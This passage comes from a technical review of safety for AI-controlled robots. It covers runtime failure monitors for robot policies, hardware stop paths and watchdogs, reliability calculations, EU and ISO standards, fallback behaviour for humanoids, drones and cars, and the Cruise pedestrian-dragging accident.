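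| π0.5 | 55% / 22% | 85% / 22% | 86% / 29% |
| Fast-WAM | 30% / 18% | 52% / 33% | 66% / 11% |

SAFE caught 84% of π0's failures but only 49% of OpenVLA's on the same ten tasks. OpenVLA's features may contain less information about the outcome. Successes and failures overlapped far more in Liu and colleagues' plot of those features than in Gu and colleagues' plot for π0-FAST, although the two groups used different plotting methods. All three monitors caught their smallest share of failures with Fast-WAM, a world-action model (a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change). Fast-WAM performed a different selection of tasks, so the model type may not be the reason.

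STAC's false-alarm rate changed most, from 6% of successes in the box-closing test to between 64% and 79%, by the same calculation, with π0, π0.5 and Fast-WAM. Liu and colleagues ran their competitors' methods themselves and had an interest in beating them, so somebody else might get better results from STAC. Still, a false-alarm rate measured on one policy is clearly a poor guide to the rate on another.

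Moving a trained monitor to another policy without retraining is even harder. SAFE can't be transferred directly because it uses a VLA's internal features, which differ between models, but ActProbe can because its input is the policy's actions. When Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on the VLA GR00T and applied it to π0.5, its AUC was between 58% and 70%, depending on the type of task. This is better than guessing but not good enough to decide when a robot should stop.

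### Unsafe successes count as normal

These monitors learn what is normal from the outcome of the task. Gu and colleagues label a rollout as a failure only if the robot doesn't complete its task, and ActProbe and ReAP use the same kind of label. FIPER, STAC and RC-NF learn only from successful rollouts. A rollout in which the coffee can reaches the plate but the bottle ends up on the floor is an unsafe success, and all of these monitors would treat it as normal.

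Conformal prediction can make this worse. In SafeStage, about 71% of the successes were unsafe. If a developer calibrated a monitor on all the successes with a target of 5%, the method would limit alarms to 5% of them, safe and unsafe together. Even if every alarm fell on an unsafe success, the monitor would flag only about 7% of the unsafe successes, so the limit on false stops would cause it to miss most of the accidents.

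Monitors for task failure may still prevent some harm, since failed rollouts in the SafeManip study were also riskier. How much harm they prevent is unclear, because the main results for SAFE, FIPER, Sentinel, ActProbe and ReAP are based only on whether the task succeeded.

Developers could label each rollout with step-by-step rules like those in SafeManip and calibrate the monitor only on successful rollouts that broke none of them. But someone would have to write the rules, and learned monitors are attractive largely because they don't need any. Writing rules for the few most important hazards and using task failure as the label for the rest might be a reasonable compromise.

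### Warning time and the point of commitment

An alarm prevents harm only if it leaves enough time to stop before the point of commitment. If $t_{\text{respond}}$ is the time from the alarm to the start of braking and $t_{\text{stop}}$ is the stopping time, the condition is

$$t_{\text{alarm}} + t_{\text{respond}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{commit}}$$

Most studies report the alarm time as a share of the rollout, which doesn't show whether the alarm came early enough. For example, an alarm 30% of the way through a 30-second rollout comes after 9 seconds. That is too late if the robot lifts a coffee can after 8 seconds, but leaves plenty of time if it lifts the can after 20.

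Even these percentages aren't comparable between studies. Römer and colleagues average only over the failures they caught, while Gu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues count each missed failure as 100%. If a monitor caught half of all failures, always 20% of the way through, the first method would give 20% and the second 60%.

Some researchers have compared when the alarm was raised with when the failure happened. Gu and colleagues marked by hand when a failure happened or when the robot needed help, and report that SAFE could raise the alarm early in the rollout, potentially before the failure. In an additional analysis, Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model estimate when each failure began. Huang and colleagues claim that ActProbe raises alarms before a failure becomes visible. Agia, however, says Sentinel detects failures as they occur and isn't designed to predict them.

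These comparisons are more relevant to a safety check, but a failure can become visible well after the last chance to prevent it. For example, a bottle visibly falls only after the can has left the table. Averaging also hides the late alarms, which are the ones that fail to prevent harm.

SafeStage's software already records the moment of commitment in each simulated rollout. Running a monitor on those tasks would show how often its alarm comes early enough for the robot to stop, and how often it comes after the robot has lifted the can.

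## The hardware that carries out a stop

An early alarm helps only if something then stops the motors. In industrial robots, stopping them usually takes a chain of separate components: a safety sensor, a safety controller, a network, the drives that power the motors, and the brakes. A fault in any of them can leave the robot moving after a correct alarm.

### From the sensor to the brake

Some robot arms have a laser scanner that monitors the floor around them. While the area is clear, the scanner keeps a voltage on two separate output wires. When somebody steps in, it switches both off, which stops the robot. A cut wire or a dead scanner also stops the robot, so these common faults don't leave people unprotected.

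The wires lead to a safety controller, which typically has two processors that check each other's results. If one wire loses its voltage and the other doesn't, the controller treats the mismatch as a fault and stops the robot. It sends the stop command over a network that may also carry ordinary data. Each safety message therefore includes a sequence number and a checksum, and must arrive by a deadline. If a message is missing, repeated, damaged or late, the drive stops the motor.

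A drive feeds its motor by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second. To remove the torque, the drive blocks the switching signals, and the motor can't move the arm, whatever target the policy sends. The arm still has momentum, and gravity still pulls on it, so it also needs a brake. Springs press the brake shut unless a powered electromagnet holds it open, so a power cut closes it.

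The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets similar conditions in law. A loss of power or of the network connection must not create a hazard, prevent a stop that has already been ordered, or make the machine drop what it is holding. A gripper that holds a glass by motor force alone would drop it when the power failed, so the gripper needs a spring or a self-locking gear.

### The three stop categories

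IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. Another standard, IEC 61800-5-2, defines the matching functions inside the drive.

| Stop category | What happens | Drive function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The drive cuts motor power at once | Safe torque off (STO) |
| 1 | The motors brake the robot, then the drive cuts power | Safe stop 1 (SS1) |
| 2 | The motors brake the robot and hold it under power | Safe stop 2 (SS2), then safe operating stop (SOS) |

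A category 0 stop is the simplest and works even if the motor control is faulty. But the motors can't help with braking, and the arm may leave its planned path. If the mechanical brake takes 80 milliseconds to close, as in the earlier delay budget, a freely falling load drops about 3 centimetres in that time.

A category 1 stop keeps the arm under control while it slows down. An arm moving at 1 metre per second and decelerating at 2.5 metres per second squared stops in 0.4 seconds, after travelling 20 centimetres. A simple version of SS1 starts a timer and cuts the power after a fixed time, for example 0.5 seconds. If the motors fail to brake and the arm keeps its speed, it travels 50 centimetres before the power is cut. A better version compares the arm's actual speed with the planned speed as it slows, and might cut the power 50 milliseconds into the same failure, after the arm has travelled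 5 centimetres.

Category 2 suits brief interruptions, such as a worker reaching in to straighten a part, because the robot can resume quickly. But the motors still have power, so a fault could move the arm. The SOS function measures the arm's position and cuts the power if the arm drifts. The Machinery Regulation also requires monitoring whenever a stop leaves the motors powered. Under IEC 60204-1, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

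Drives can also enforce a speed limit through a function called safely limited speed. No reaction can soften the first peak of a hard impact, so a speed limit that holds regardless of the policy's commands is at least as valuable as a fast stop.

### Watchdogs and heartbeats

A crashed computer can't report its own failure, so the AI computer sends a heartbeat, a short message at regular intervals, to a watchdog in the safety controller. The watchdog stops the robot when the messages stop arriving. If the watchdog waits 100 milliseconds, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres before the watchdog triggers the stop.

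A heartbeat should come from the control loop itself and include a number that advances only when the policy has processed a new camera image. If a small separate program sends the heartbeat, it shows only that that program is running, and it can continue for hours after the policy has frozen. Monitoring the motor commands isn't enough either, because they can also continue after the policy fails. The humanoid policy described at the start supplies 20 actions per chunk at 50 Hz, so its commands continue for up to 0.4 seconds after a failure, or indefinitely if the software then repeats the last command.

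UniLabSim is a software project for training robot policies. Its *Hardware Safety Layers* documentation describes a watchdog as one of several checks between the policy and the motor driver. When commands stop, the controller either holds the last safe target or enters a safe state chosen by the developer. Holding works for an arm in free space but not for one that has trapped a hand, so the choice should depend on the situation.

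The stop path has to work without the AI computer because that computer is the part most likely to malfunction. If it also carried out the stop, a single fault, such as running out of memory, could disable both the policy and the protection against it. The AI computer may request a stop, but it must not be able to cancel one, and stopping must not depend on it.

The Machinery Regulation gives stop controls priority over start controls and requires the emergency stop to work in every operating mode. Releasing the emergency stop button must not restart the machine.

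### How engineers rate reliability

A safety function is a protective function whose reliability has been assessed against an industrial standard. The assessment measures the rate of dangerous failures, those that leave the function unable to protect people when they need it. ISO 13849-1 divides these rates into performance levels a to e, while IEC 61508 and related standards use safety integrity levels (SIL).

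| Performance level | Comparable SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 1 to 3 per million | 0.33 to 1 million hours |
| d | 2 | 0.1 to 1 per million | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 per million | 10 to 100 million hours |

Industrial robots commonly need level d for their main safety functions. A dangerous failure can cause an accident only if somebody is in the robot's way before anyone notices and repairs the fault.

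Nobody waits a million hours to establish such a rate. Manufacturers publish failure data for relays, sensors and drives, and engineers combine the figures. For two identical channels, either of which can stop the robot, a rough formula is

$$\lambda_{\text{system}} \approx \lambda^2 T + \beta\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the dangerous failure rate of one channel, $T$ is the time between tests that would reveal a failed channel, and $\beta$ is the share of failures that disable both channels together. Suppose each channel fails ten times per million hours, a test runs every 24 hours, and 2% of failures have a common cause. Independent double failures contribute only 0.0024 per million hours. Common causes contribute 0.2, about 80 times as much, and decide the result.

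Running two copies of the same neural network on the same image would add very little, because if one misses a person in a dark coat, the other does too. A camera and a laser scanner are a better pair because they fail under different conditions.

### The three-million-hour problem

Suppose a developer wants to show by operation alone that a learned monitor, such as one that detects people, has at most one dangerous failure per million hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To support the claim with 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5% for a monitor that only just misses the target:

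$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

If $\lambda$ is one dangerous failure per million hours, $T$ is about 3 million hours, or 342 years for one robot. A fleet of 100 robots running day and night would need almost three and a half years without a dangerous failure. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. In principle, the count of hours restarts from zero if the model is retrained or the robot gets a new camera.

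A low miss rate is still hard to demonstrate when developers count encounters with people instead of hours. If somebody approaches the robot ten times an hour, one miss per million hours is one miss in 10 million approaches, and demonstrating that rate requires 30 million approaches without a miss. Developers can replay recordings faster than real time, but a thousand edited copies of one recording aren't a thousand independent encounters. STAC, which had the best result among the failure monitors, caught 99% of failures and so missed one in a hundred.

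Safety standards apply failure rates mainly to hardware, which breaks at random. For software, they rely on a controlled development process, with written requirements, reviews and tests that engineers can trace to each requirement. This process is hard to apply to a neural network because no line of its code corresponds to "detect a kneeling person".

The calculation rules out operating hours as the only evidence that a learned monitor is safe, at least for a developer who also wants to update the model. It doesn't prove that the monitor is unsafe. A developer can narrow the conditions in which the monitor has to work, or add a different kind of sensor, so that the model doesn't have to perform as well by itself.

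### Testing the path with deliberate faults

The rest of the path is easier to test because engineers can cause most of its faults on purpose, a method called fault injection. UniLabSim recommends three such tests before anyone connects the policy to real motors.

The first test sends the safety layer a command containing NaN ("not a number"), the result of dividing zero by zero. The layer has to reject the command, but a simple check for "target above the limit" would let it through because any comparison with NaN counts as false. The second test sends a joint target outside the permitted range and confirms that the layer applies the limits in the current configuration file, since limits copied by hand may be out of date. The third cuts the policy's feed while the robot is running and confirms that the controller enters its safe state. UniLabSim's own code includes only a simulated prototype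 of this path, so these tests are a starting point for a real robot.

The hardware also needs to be tested with deliberate faults. Engineers can cut one of the scanner's two wires, connect the wires to each other, unplug the network, or delay and repeat safety messages. A frozen picture is an especially useful camera fault to test because messages keep arriving on time, so an ordinary watchdog doesn't react even though the scene in them never changes.

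| Injected fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| One of two input wires cut | The controller detects the mismatch and stops the robot |
| Safety message repeated or delayed | The drive rejects it and stops |
| AI computer switched off | The watchdog stops the robot |
| Camera picture frozen | A check on image content or timestamps raises an alarm |
| Motor fails to brake during a category 1 stop | The drive cuts the power and the mechanical brake closes |

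Engineers have to measure stopping time under full load, with the policy, all cameras and data recording running together while the arm moves fast, outstretched and carrying its heaviest object. They should time each stop from when the hazard appears until the arm is still, using an instrument separate from the robot's own clock. If none of 300 stops is late, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of stops are late.

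Fault injection tests only the faults that testers thought of. It can show that a stop path is broken and gives good evidence about each fault tested, but it can't produce a failure rate for a learned detector when nobody knows which inputs it handles worst.

### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

In June 2026 NVIDIA announced Halos for Robotics, a package of hardware and software meant to put AI perception and safety functions on one platform. The following description comes from NVIDIA, which sells the platform.

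The IGX Thor computer runs the AI models. The same chip also contains a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clock, inputs and outputs. NVIDIA describes it as physically isolated from the main processors and capable of SIL 3. "Capable" means that a SIL 3 safety function can use the safety island, provided the rest of the function also qualifies.

One application uses cameras mounted around a worksite. An AI model detects and tracks people and vehicles and turns their movements into events, such as "a person has entered the loading area". A second program combines the events from several cameras and discards those that arrive too late. A decision program on the safety island can then stop the robot, change its speed, or temporarily mute its onboard safety sensors. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data. If it finds any of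 these, the onboard safety sensors become active again.

NVIDIA describes a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Its onboard sensors mistake the trailer walls and cargo for obstacles, so the forklift crawls or stops. The system mutes those sensors when the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, and reactivates them as soon as a worker enters.

If the cameras take 0.5 seconds to respond, and the forklift then reacts and brakes like Or's warehouse robot, it comes to a stop 1.5 seconds after the worker enters. By then the worker may have walked 2.4 metres and the forklift may have moved 1.35 metres towards them, so the loading area has to extend at least 3.75 metres, plus margins. These figures are illustrative because NVIDIA's announcement doesn't give a stopping time.

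It also does not include a rate of missed people, which is the more important number. If the AI model overlooks someone, the safety island can mute the sensors even while running its program perfectly. Discarding late events is safe only if the system treats a missing event as a reason to stop muting. Otherwise, it would treat a worker whose arrival it detected too late as absent.

Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is building IGX Thor and the Halos software into its system for detecting people. It is also using NVIDIA's inspection laboratory to check Digit's safety software before an outside body certifies it. Agility has thus committed to using the platform in a product under development, but that is not yet evidence that the result is safe.

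NVIDIA reports that two independent certification companies, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, have assessed parts of the platform, and that TÜV Rheinland inspected the concept for the forklift. Inspecting a concept tests the reasoning behind a design, but not how often the cameras miss somebody in a real warehouse. The accredited laboratory that inspects how customers have integrated NVIDIA's products belongs to NVIDIA itself, and final certification has to come from a separate company.

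### Whether AI may switch off a conventional sensor

The argument for giving learned perception a larger role starts with the harm that false stops cause. Andrew Singletary argues in *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (Electronic Design, 2025) that abrupt full stops slow production and can damage equipment, and that an emergency stop doesn't help engineers understand what went wrong. He runs 3Laws, which sells an alternative based on barrier functions. Frequent stops can also reduce safety, because people are tempted to bypass a device that keeps interrupting their work.

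Singletary's argument supports correcting a robot's motion before a stop becomes necessary, but it isn't enough by itself to justify trusting a neural network to find the people whose positions a barrier filter needs.

The more cautious position is to keep the conventional stop path active at all times and allow learned perception only to add stops or slow the robot. As an invented example of the risk, a scanner might miss one person in 100,000 while an AI camera system misses one in 1,000.

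| Arrangement | People missed by the combined system |
|---|---|
| Scanner alone | 1 in 100,000 |
| Either one can stop the robot | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million |
| Camera system mutes the scanner when it detects nobody | 1 in 1,000 while muting is possible |

When either the scanner or the camera system can stop the robot, even mediocre cameras leave people no worse protected than the scanner alone would. Multiplying the two miss rates to estimate the combined rate assumes that the devices miss people independently. If the cameras can instead mute the scanner, anyone they overlook is unprotected, however reliable the scanner is. Muting therefore requires evidence about the camera system as strong as the evidence for the scanner.

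The cautious arrangement can also reduce the number of stops. If the AI detects someone approaching and slows the robot early, the person may never come close enough to trigger the scanner at the lower speed. The AI doesn't have to be proven reliable, because the scanner still stops the robot if the AI fails to slow it.

It can't help the forklift in the trailer, though, because the conventional sensor there can't tell the trailer wall from a person, and the wall is still there when the forklift slows down. An operator has to accept the slow loading, buy a sensor that can tell the two apart, or let another system override the one on board. The disagreement is about cases like this. A partial solution is to mute the sensors only while the drives enforce a low speed and a contact-sensitive bumper remains active, so that an overlooked person gets only a gentle push. But a slow forklift can still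 crush somebody against a wall, and the low speed loses some of the time that muting was supposed to save.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required safety functions to meet performance level d, with a structure that tolerates a single fault. The 2025 edition sets out the requirements for individual functions more explicitly, but it doesn't cover how to assess a neural network used in a safety function.

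ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) describes risks and methods both for AI inside a safety function and for conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. A more detailed successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. According to BSI, the British standards body, it keeps the same scope, so it leaves room for both positions on learned perception. The comment period on a committee draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. NVIDIA states that it has a leading role in this work, so a company with products to certify is helping to write the criteria.

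### The EU's rules and their dates

The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). From then on, manufacturers can't certify certain learned safety components themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists "safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" among the categories that need assessment by an outside body.

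The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only models that keep learning during use, which would exclude most robot perception systems because their developers freeze them before sale. Intertek (2025) argues for a broad reading that includes frozen models, since their behaviour also comes from learning rather than programming. Intertek benefits from the broad reading because it sells assessments, but Gowling WLG also expects outside certification for any machine that uses machine learning for a safety function. A manufacturer planning a product for 2027 would take a considerable risk by assuming that such a machine won't need it.

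The regulation also requires machines with self-evolving systems to stay within their defined task and movement space. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.

The AI Act, the EU's general AI law, would have added its own requirements to these. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that on 27 July 2026. The European Commission must now add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, and the additions must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that, until then, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they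 comply.

Critics see a gap in protection. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes an AI forklift that fails to detect a colleague and doesn't brake, with no record to show the driver why. The Machinery Regulation does require records for self-evolving safety systems, but only so that authorities can request them, which wouldn't help the driver. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in other regulated products to the same day in August 2028, so the delay is smaller than it first appears. Whether the later rules protect people equally well depends on what the Commission writes.

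It also depends on what counts as a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes AI that triggers a safe stop when conditions become dangerous. Under the draft, AI sold for another purpose also counts if its failure, which can include responding too late, would endanger people. That would probably cover a system that mutes a forklift's sensors to speed up loading. However, the draft predates the Omnibus, which called for a clearer and more targeted definition.

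Robots that have to balance fit poorly into these rules because cutting the power can make them fall. A separate standard for them, ISO 25785-1, is still in preparation.

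## What the robot should do when a check fires

If a check cuts the power to an industrial arm, brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of learned models that predict how a scene will change, therefore treats a safe stop as a state the machine has to reach, which takes more than cancelling the current action. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) similarly argues in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping halfway through a movement in a factory can create a risk, so engineers should define and approve the ways out of each movement in advance.

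### Arms, grippers, drones and cars

An arm that freezes while somebody's hand is trapped under it keeps pressing on the hand. Backing away along the path the arm just took is usually safer, since that path was free a moment earlier. In the earlier clamping example, the arm behaved like a spring of 2,000 newtons per metre, so it has to retreat 7.5 centimetres to remove a force of 150 newtons. At 0.25 metres per second this takes 0.3 seconds, and the motors need power throughout. Without power, somebody has to release the brakes by hand, and should support the arm first so it doesn't sink onto the trapped hand.

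When a check fires, a gripper holding a load should keep its grip while the arm slows down, and let go only after the arm has lowered the load onto something, because opening sooner would drop it. Lowering a pan by 30 centimetres at 10 centimetres per second takes 3 seconds. A spring can keep the gripper closed on the pan without electricity, but the arm still needs power to lower it. If the gripper has closed on a finger, however, it has to open at once.

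A drone that switches off its motors at 20 metres hits the ground two seconds later at about 70 kilometres per hour. Hovering is safe only until the battery runs out, so the drone eventually has to land. Descending at 2 metres per second takes 10 seconds and uses less than one watt-hour for a small drone that draws 300 watts. Finding a clear place to land is harder, especially if the check fired because the camera had failed.

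*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) proposes planning the fallback before anything goes wrong. It defines a recovery set, a group of states in which a simple controller can keep the robot safe using only the sensors that still work. For a drone, one such set is zero height and zero speed, because a landed drone with its motors off stays where it is. During normal flight, the planner accepts only movements from which the drone could still reach that set.

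A car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour takes about 15 seconds to reach a lay-by 300 metres ahead, braking gently. The steering, the brakes and enough sensors to find the lay-by have to work throughout.

A fallback can also fail because too many machines use it at once. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across part of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff first. The blackout caused a surge of these requests, and the cars waited in the road for answers.

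### When a humanoid has to stop

Neura Robotics, a German company, makes a two-legged robot that weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms), according to Mint. If a robot of that weight has its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases about 700 joules. If it is 1.7 metres tall and falls like a rigid pole, it can land on anyone within 1.7 metres of its feet, and its head is moving at about 7 metres per second when it hits.

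Walking slowly gives people time to move away and makes collisions gentler, but it hardly reduces the energy of a fall, nearly all of which comes from the robot's height. China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, suggest a maximum of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to the *Beijing Daily* (2026). At that speed, an 80-kilogram robot has 10 joules of energy from walking.

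A controlled crouch removes some of the robot's potential energy before it loses power. If the robot halves the height of its centre of mass, a later fall releases about half as much energy, and the robot reaches less far. If it needs one second to finish its step and another to crouch, and draws a kilowatt throughout, it uses 2,000 joules, or about 0.6 watt-hours, which is a few per cent of what a phone battery holds.

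A small reserve battery could supply that energy, but the motors also need working wiring, and the robot needs a working balance controller. If the VLA has failed, the whole-body controller beneath it can still carry out the crouch. If the balance controller has failed, or a knee no longer responds, the robot needs a fallback that doesn't depend on balance.

Neura's founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that the company's robot first tries to recover its balance after a fault such as an unresponsive knee. If it can't, it makes a controlled collapse onto itself, like an imploding building. This would keep the body close to its feet and protect people standing a metre away. But a freely falling body drops 45 centimetres in only 0.3 seconds, so somebody kneeling at the robot's feet would have no time to move. Reger described the intended design but gave no measured forces or landing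 distances.

Agility announced in 2025 that its humanoid, Digit, had a category 1 stop, which brakes the robot before cutting its power. For a legged robot, this is safe only if the robot stops in a posture it can hold without power. At the auto-parts factory mentioned earlier, Agility also keeps people at a distance with a Plexiglas cage, so the robot can't reach them if it falls.

Other companies avoid legs. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics of its robot into a wheeled base. One of its founders told the Journal that the robot "will not fall" because its centre of mass is low. A wide, heavy base makes cutting the power much safer, but the robot could still tip over on a ramp or with a heavy load on an outstretched arm.

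A buyer comparing these designs would need to know how far from its feet each robot lands and how hard it hits. The worst result matters more than the average, and finding it requires testing stops at every point in the robot's stride, with and without a load.

### The planned standard for balancing robots

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO lists it as a committee draft, so the responsible committee is still reviewing the text. The standard covers "industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability" on any number of legs or wheels, so it applies to two-wheeled balancing robots as well as humanoids.

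The proposal for the new standard explains why the existing ones aren't enough. According to ISO, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), work on the standard formally began in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told a conference in Seoul that she expected publication around May 2028, which matches the Journal's report of mid-2028. She listed falling after a loss of power among the new hazards the standard has to address.

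Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected humanoids to start working outside cages within 18 months, or by about April 2028. This is a journalist's forecast and could easily be wrong, but if it is right, the first of these robots will work beside people before the standard appears. The standard will also apply only to industrial sites, so it won't settle what a humanoid should do when it loses power in someone's kitchen.

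### The Cruise accident

A fallback can hurt someone if the software has misjudged what just happened. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 miles per hour (11 kilometres per hour). She survived with serious injuries.

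Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the car's data. Exponent's report, which Cruise published in January 2024, found that the software had detected a collision but classified it as an impact on the side of the car. Cruise had programmed the car to clear the lane after a side impact, whereas it would have stayed where it was after a frontal collision with a pedestrian.

The woman's legs were visible to a camera on the side of the car, but the software didn't classify or track them, so it planned the manoeuvre as if nobody were there. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would have stopped to investigate. The car finally stopped when a different check detected that one of its wheels was turning abnormally.

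Pulling over is often the right response, since a car stopped in its lane endangers other people, but it can be dangerous if the software has misunderstood the situation. Wrongly staying in the lane after a minor scrape blocks traffic, while wrongly driving off after hitting a person can kill them. After an impact it can't identify, the car should therefore stay still until someone has looked underneath it. A robot arm should still back away from a trapped hand, because that reverses the movement that caused the harm, whereas the Cruise car began a new one.

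Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay stopped after this kind of crash. The California Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation on 24 October, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which also investigated for Cruise, found that employees had tried to show regulators the full video but failed to tell them that the car had dragged the woman. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay federal penalties of $1.5 million and $500,000 over incomplete and false reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

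### Graded responses

Many faults don't require the robot to stop completely. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that can slow a robot arm, shorten its action chunk, correct its input, hold the arm still or end the attempt. The program works with an existing vision-language-action (VLA) model without retraining it.

ActFovea calculates where the gripper should appear in each camera image and how it should have moved since the last one, then compares this with the actual images. If the joints have moved but the image hasn't changed, the image is probably old. If the image is up to date but the proposed actions veer sideways, the fault is more likely in the actions.

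Two parts of the program can restrict the robot. One monitors the images and joint positions, and the other examines the proposed chunk. Each supplies a speed factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and a limit $h$ on how many actions the robot may execute:

$$\hat a_i = \lambda_{\text{mon}}\,\lambda_{\text{ver}}\,a_i \quad \text{for } i < h, \qquad h = \min(h_{\text{mon}}, h_{\text{ver}})$$

If the factors are 0.5 and 0.8, the arm makes 40% of each planned movement. If the limits are ten and five actions, it executes five and then gets a new chunk from the policy. The factors don't apply to the gripper, and a hold repeats the gripper's last command, so an arm that stops while holding a cup doesn't drop it.

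ActFovea can also correct images before passing them to the policy. It can shift a late image to match the arm's current position, or reconstruct the part of an image that a pattern covers. It then runs the policy on the corrected image and tests the resulting actions before the arm moves.

Yu and colleagues tested this with π0 on 40 simulated LIBERO tasks, with 50 attempts per task in each condition. They compared it with three simpler rules. One limits and smooths every movement, one always shortens the chunk, and one holds the arm whenever the images seem old. The table shows task success.

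| Disturbance | π0 alone | Limit and smooth movements | Always shorten the chunk | Hold if images seem old | ActFovea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 82.2% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| Actions drift off course | 83.1% | 70.4% | 89.9% | 84.9% | 90.1% |
| Images arrive three frames late | 76.2% | 70.2% | 70.7% | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| A pattern covers part of the images | 49.3% | 30.9% | 32.4% | 48.5% | 90.3% |

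Each simple rule fails in some conditions. Holding the arm still whenever images are late is a reasonable precaution against a frozen camera, but if every image is slightly late, the arm never finishes a task. Shorter action chunks help against drift but make the robot do worse when the camera freezes or images arrive late. Limiting and smoothing the movements lowers success in every condition, including when nothing is wrong.

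ActFovea's most impressive result, 90.3% success with a fixed pattern blended into the images, is probably the least informative about real robots, because its repair reverses exactly that kind of blending. Dirt on a lens would be harder to remove from the images. Success rates also don't measure whether the arm hit anything on the way.

In another test, Yu and colleagues froze the camera images for the rest of the attempt. No correction can help then, because the policy gets no new information. ActFovea ended all 2,000 attempts safely, with an average of two small actions after it detected the problem. They define a safe ending as one with very little motion, which they note doesn't guarantee that the arm avoids a collision. When they removed the functions that hold and stop the arm, it carried out 259 more actions, or about 13 seconds of blind movement at 20 actions per second.

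The ActFovea paper doesn't report how much delay the program adds. The program runs the policy again for each corrected picture it tries, so the delay probably grows when something is wrong. If one pass takes 67 milliseconds, as it did for π0.5 in the monitor tests described earlier, two more passes add 134 milliseconds. *CheckVLA* (2026), which tests actions for a mobile robot, avoids much of this wait by running its test while the robot is moving. At least 95% of its tests finish within one 100-millisecond control period, but requesting a new chunk from its VLA takes about 286 milliseconds.

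A robot can also back up and try again. The program in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) moves the arm back towards an earlier position when a detector predicts failure, then lets the same policy continue. With one VLA, the arm retreats by 50 to 150 steps and stops once the predicted chance of failure is below 20%. On LIBERO's long tasks, this reduced failure rates by 19 to 48%. Retreating can't undo a spill, but many failed grasps leave the scene intact enough for a second attempt.

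### Waiting for the controller to recover

A check that fires at the first sign of trouble may interrupt a controller that was about to solve the problem. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, shows this with a simulated spacecraft whose learned controller infers which actuator is faulty and adapts to it. Within the range of faults used in training, the controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's effect and 94.4% of faults that changed its strength. But a safety shield that switched to a holding mode and stayed there could prevent the controller from recovering.

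Shojaei gives the controller a deadline to recover, and the shield takes over only if the controller misses it. The deadline is set using conformal prediction, the method that sets alarm thresholds for failure monitors. A simple version uses recovery times in place of failure scores. If a developer records 99 successful recoveries and the 95th shortest takes 0.4 seconds, a deadline of 0.4 seconds would cut short about 5% of the recoveries that would have succeeded.

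Shojaei reports that with the deadline, the spacecraft's controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught cases in which the controller failed to recover. However, the deadline's reliability depends on the recorded recoveries. For faults beyond the training range, a retrained controller recovered in only 57 to 67% of cases, and those recoveries may take a different amount of time from the recorded ones.

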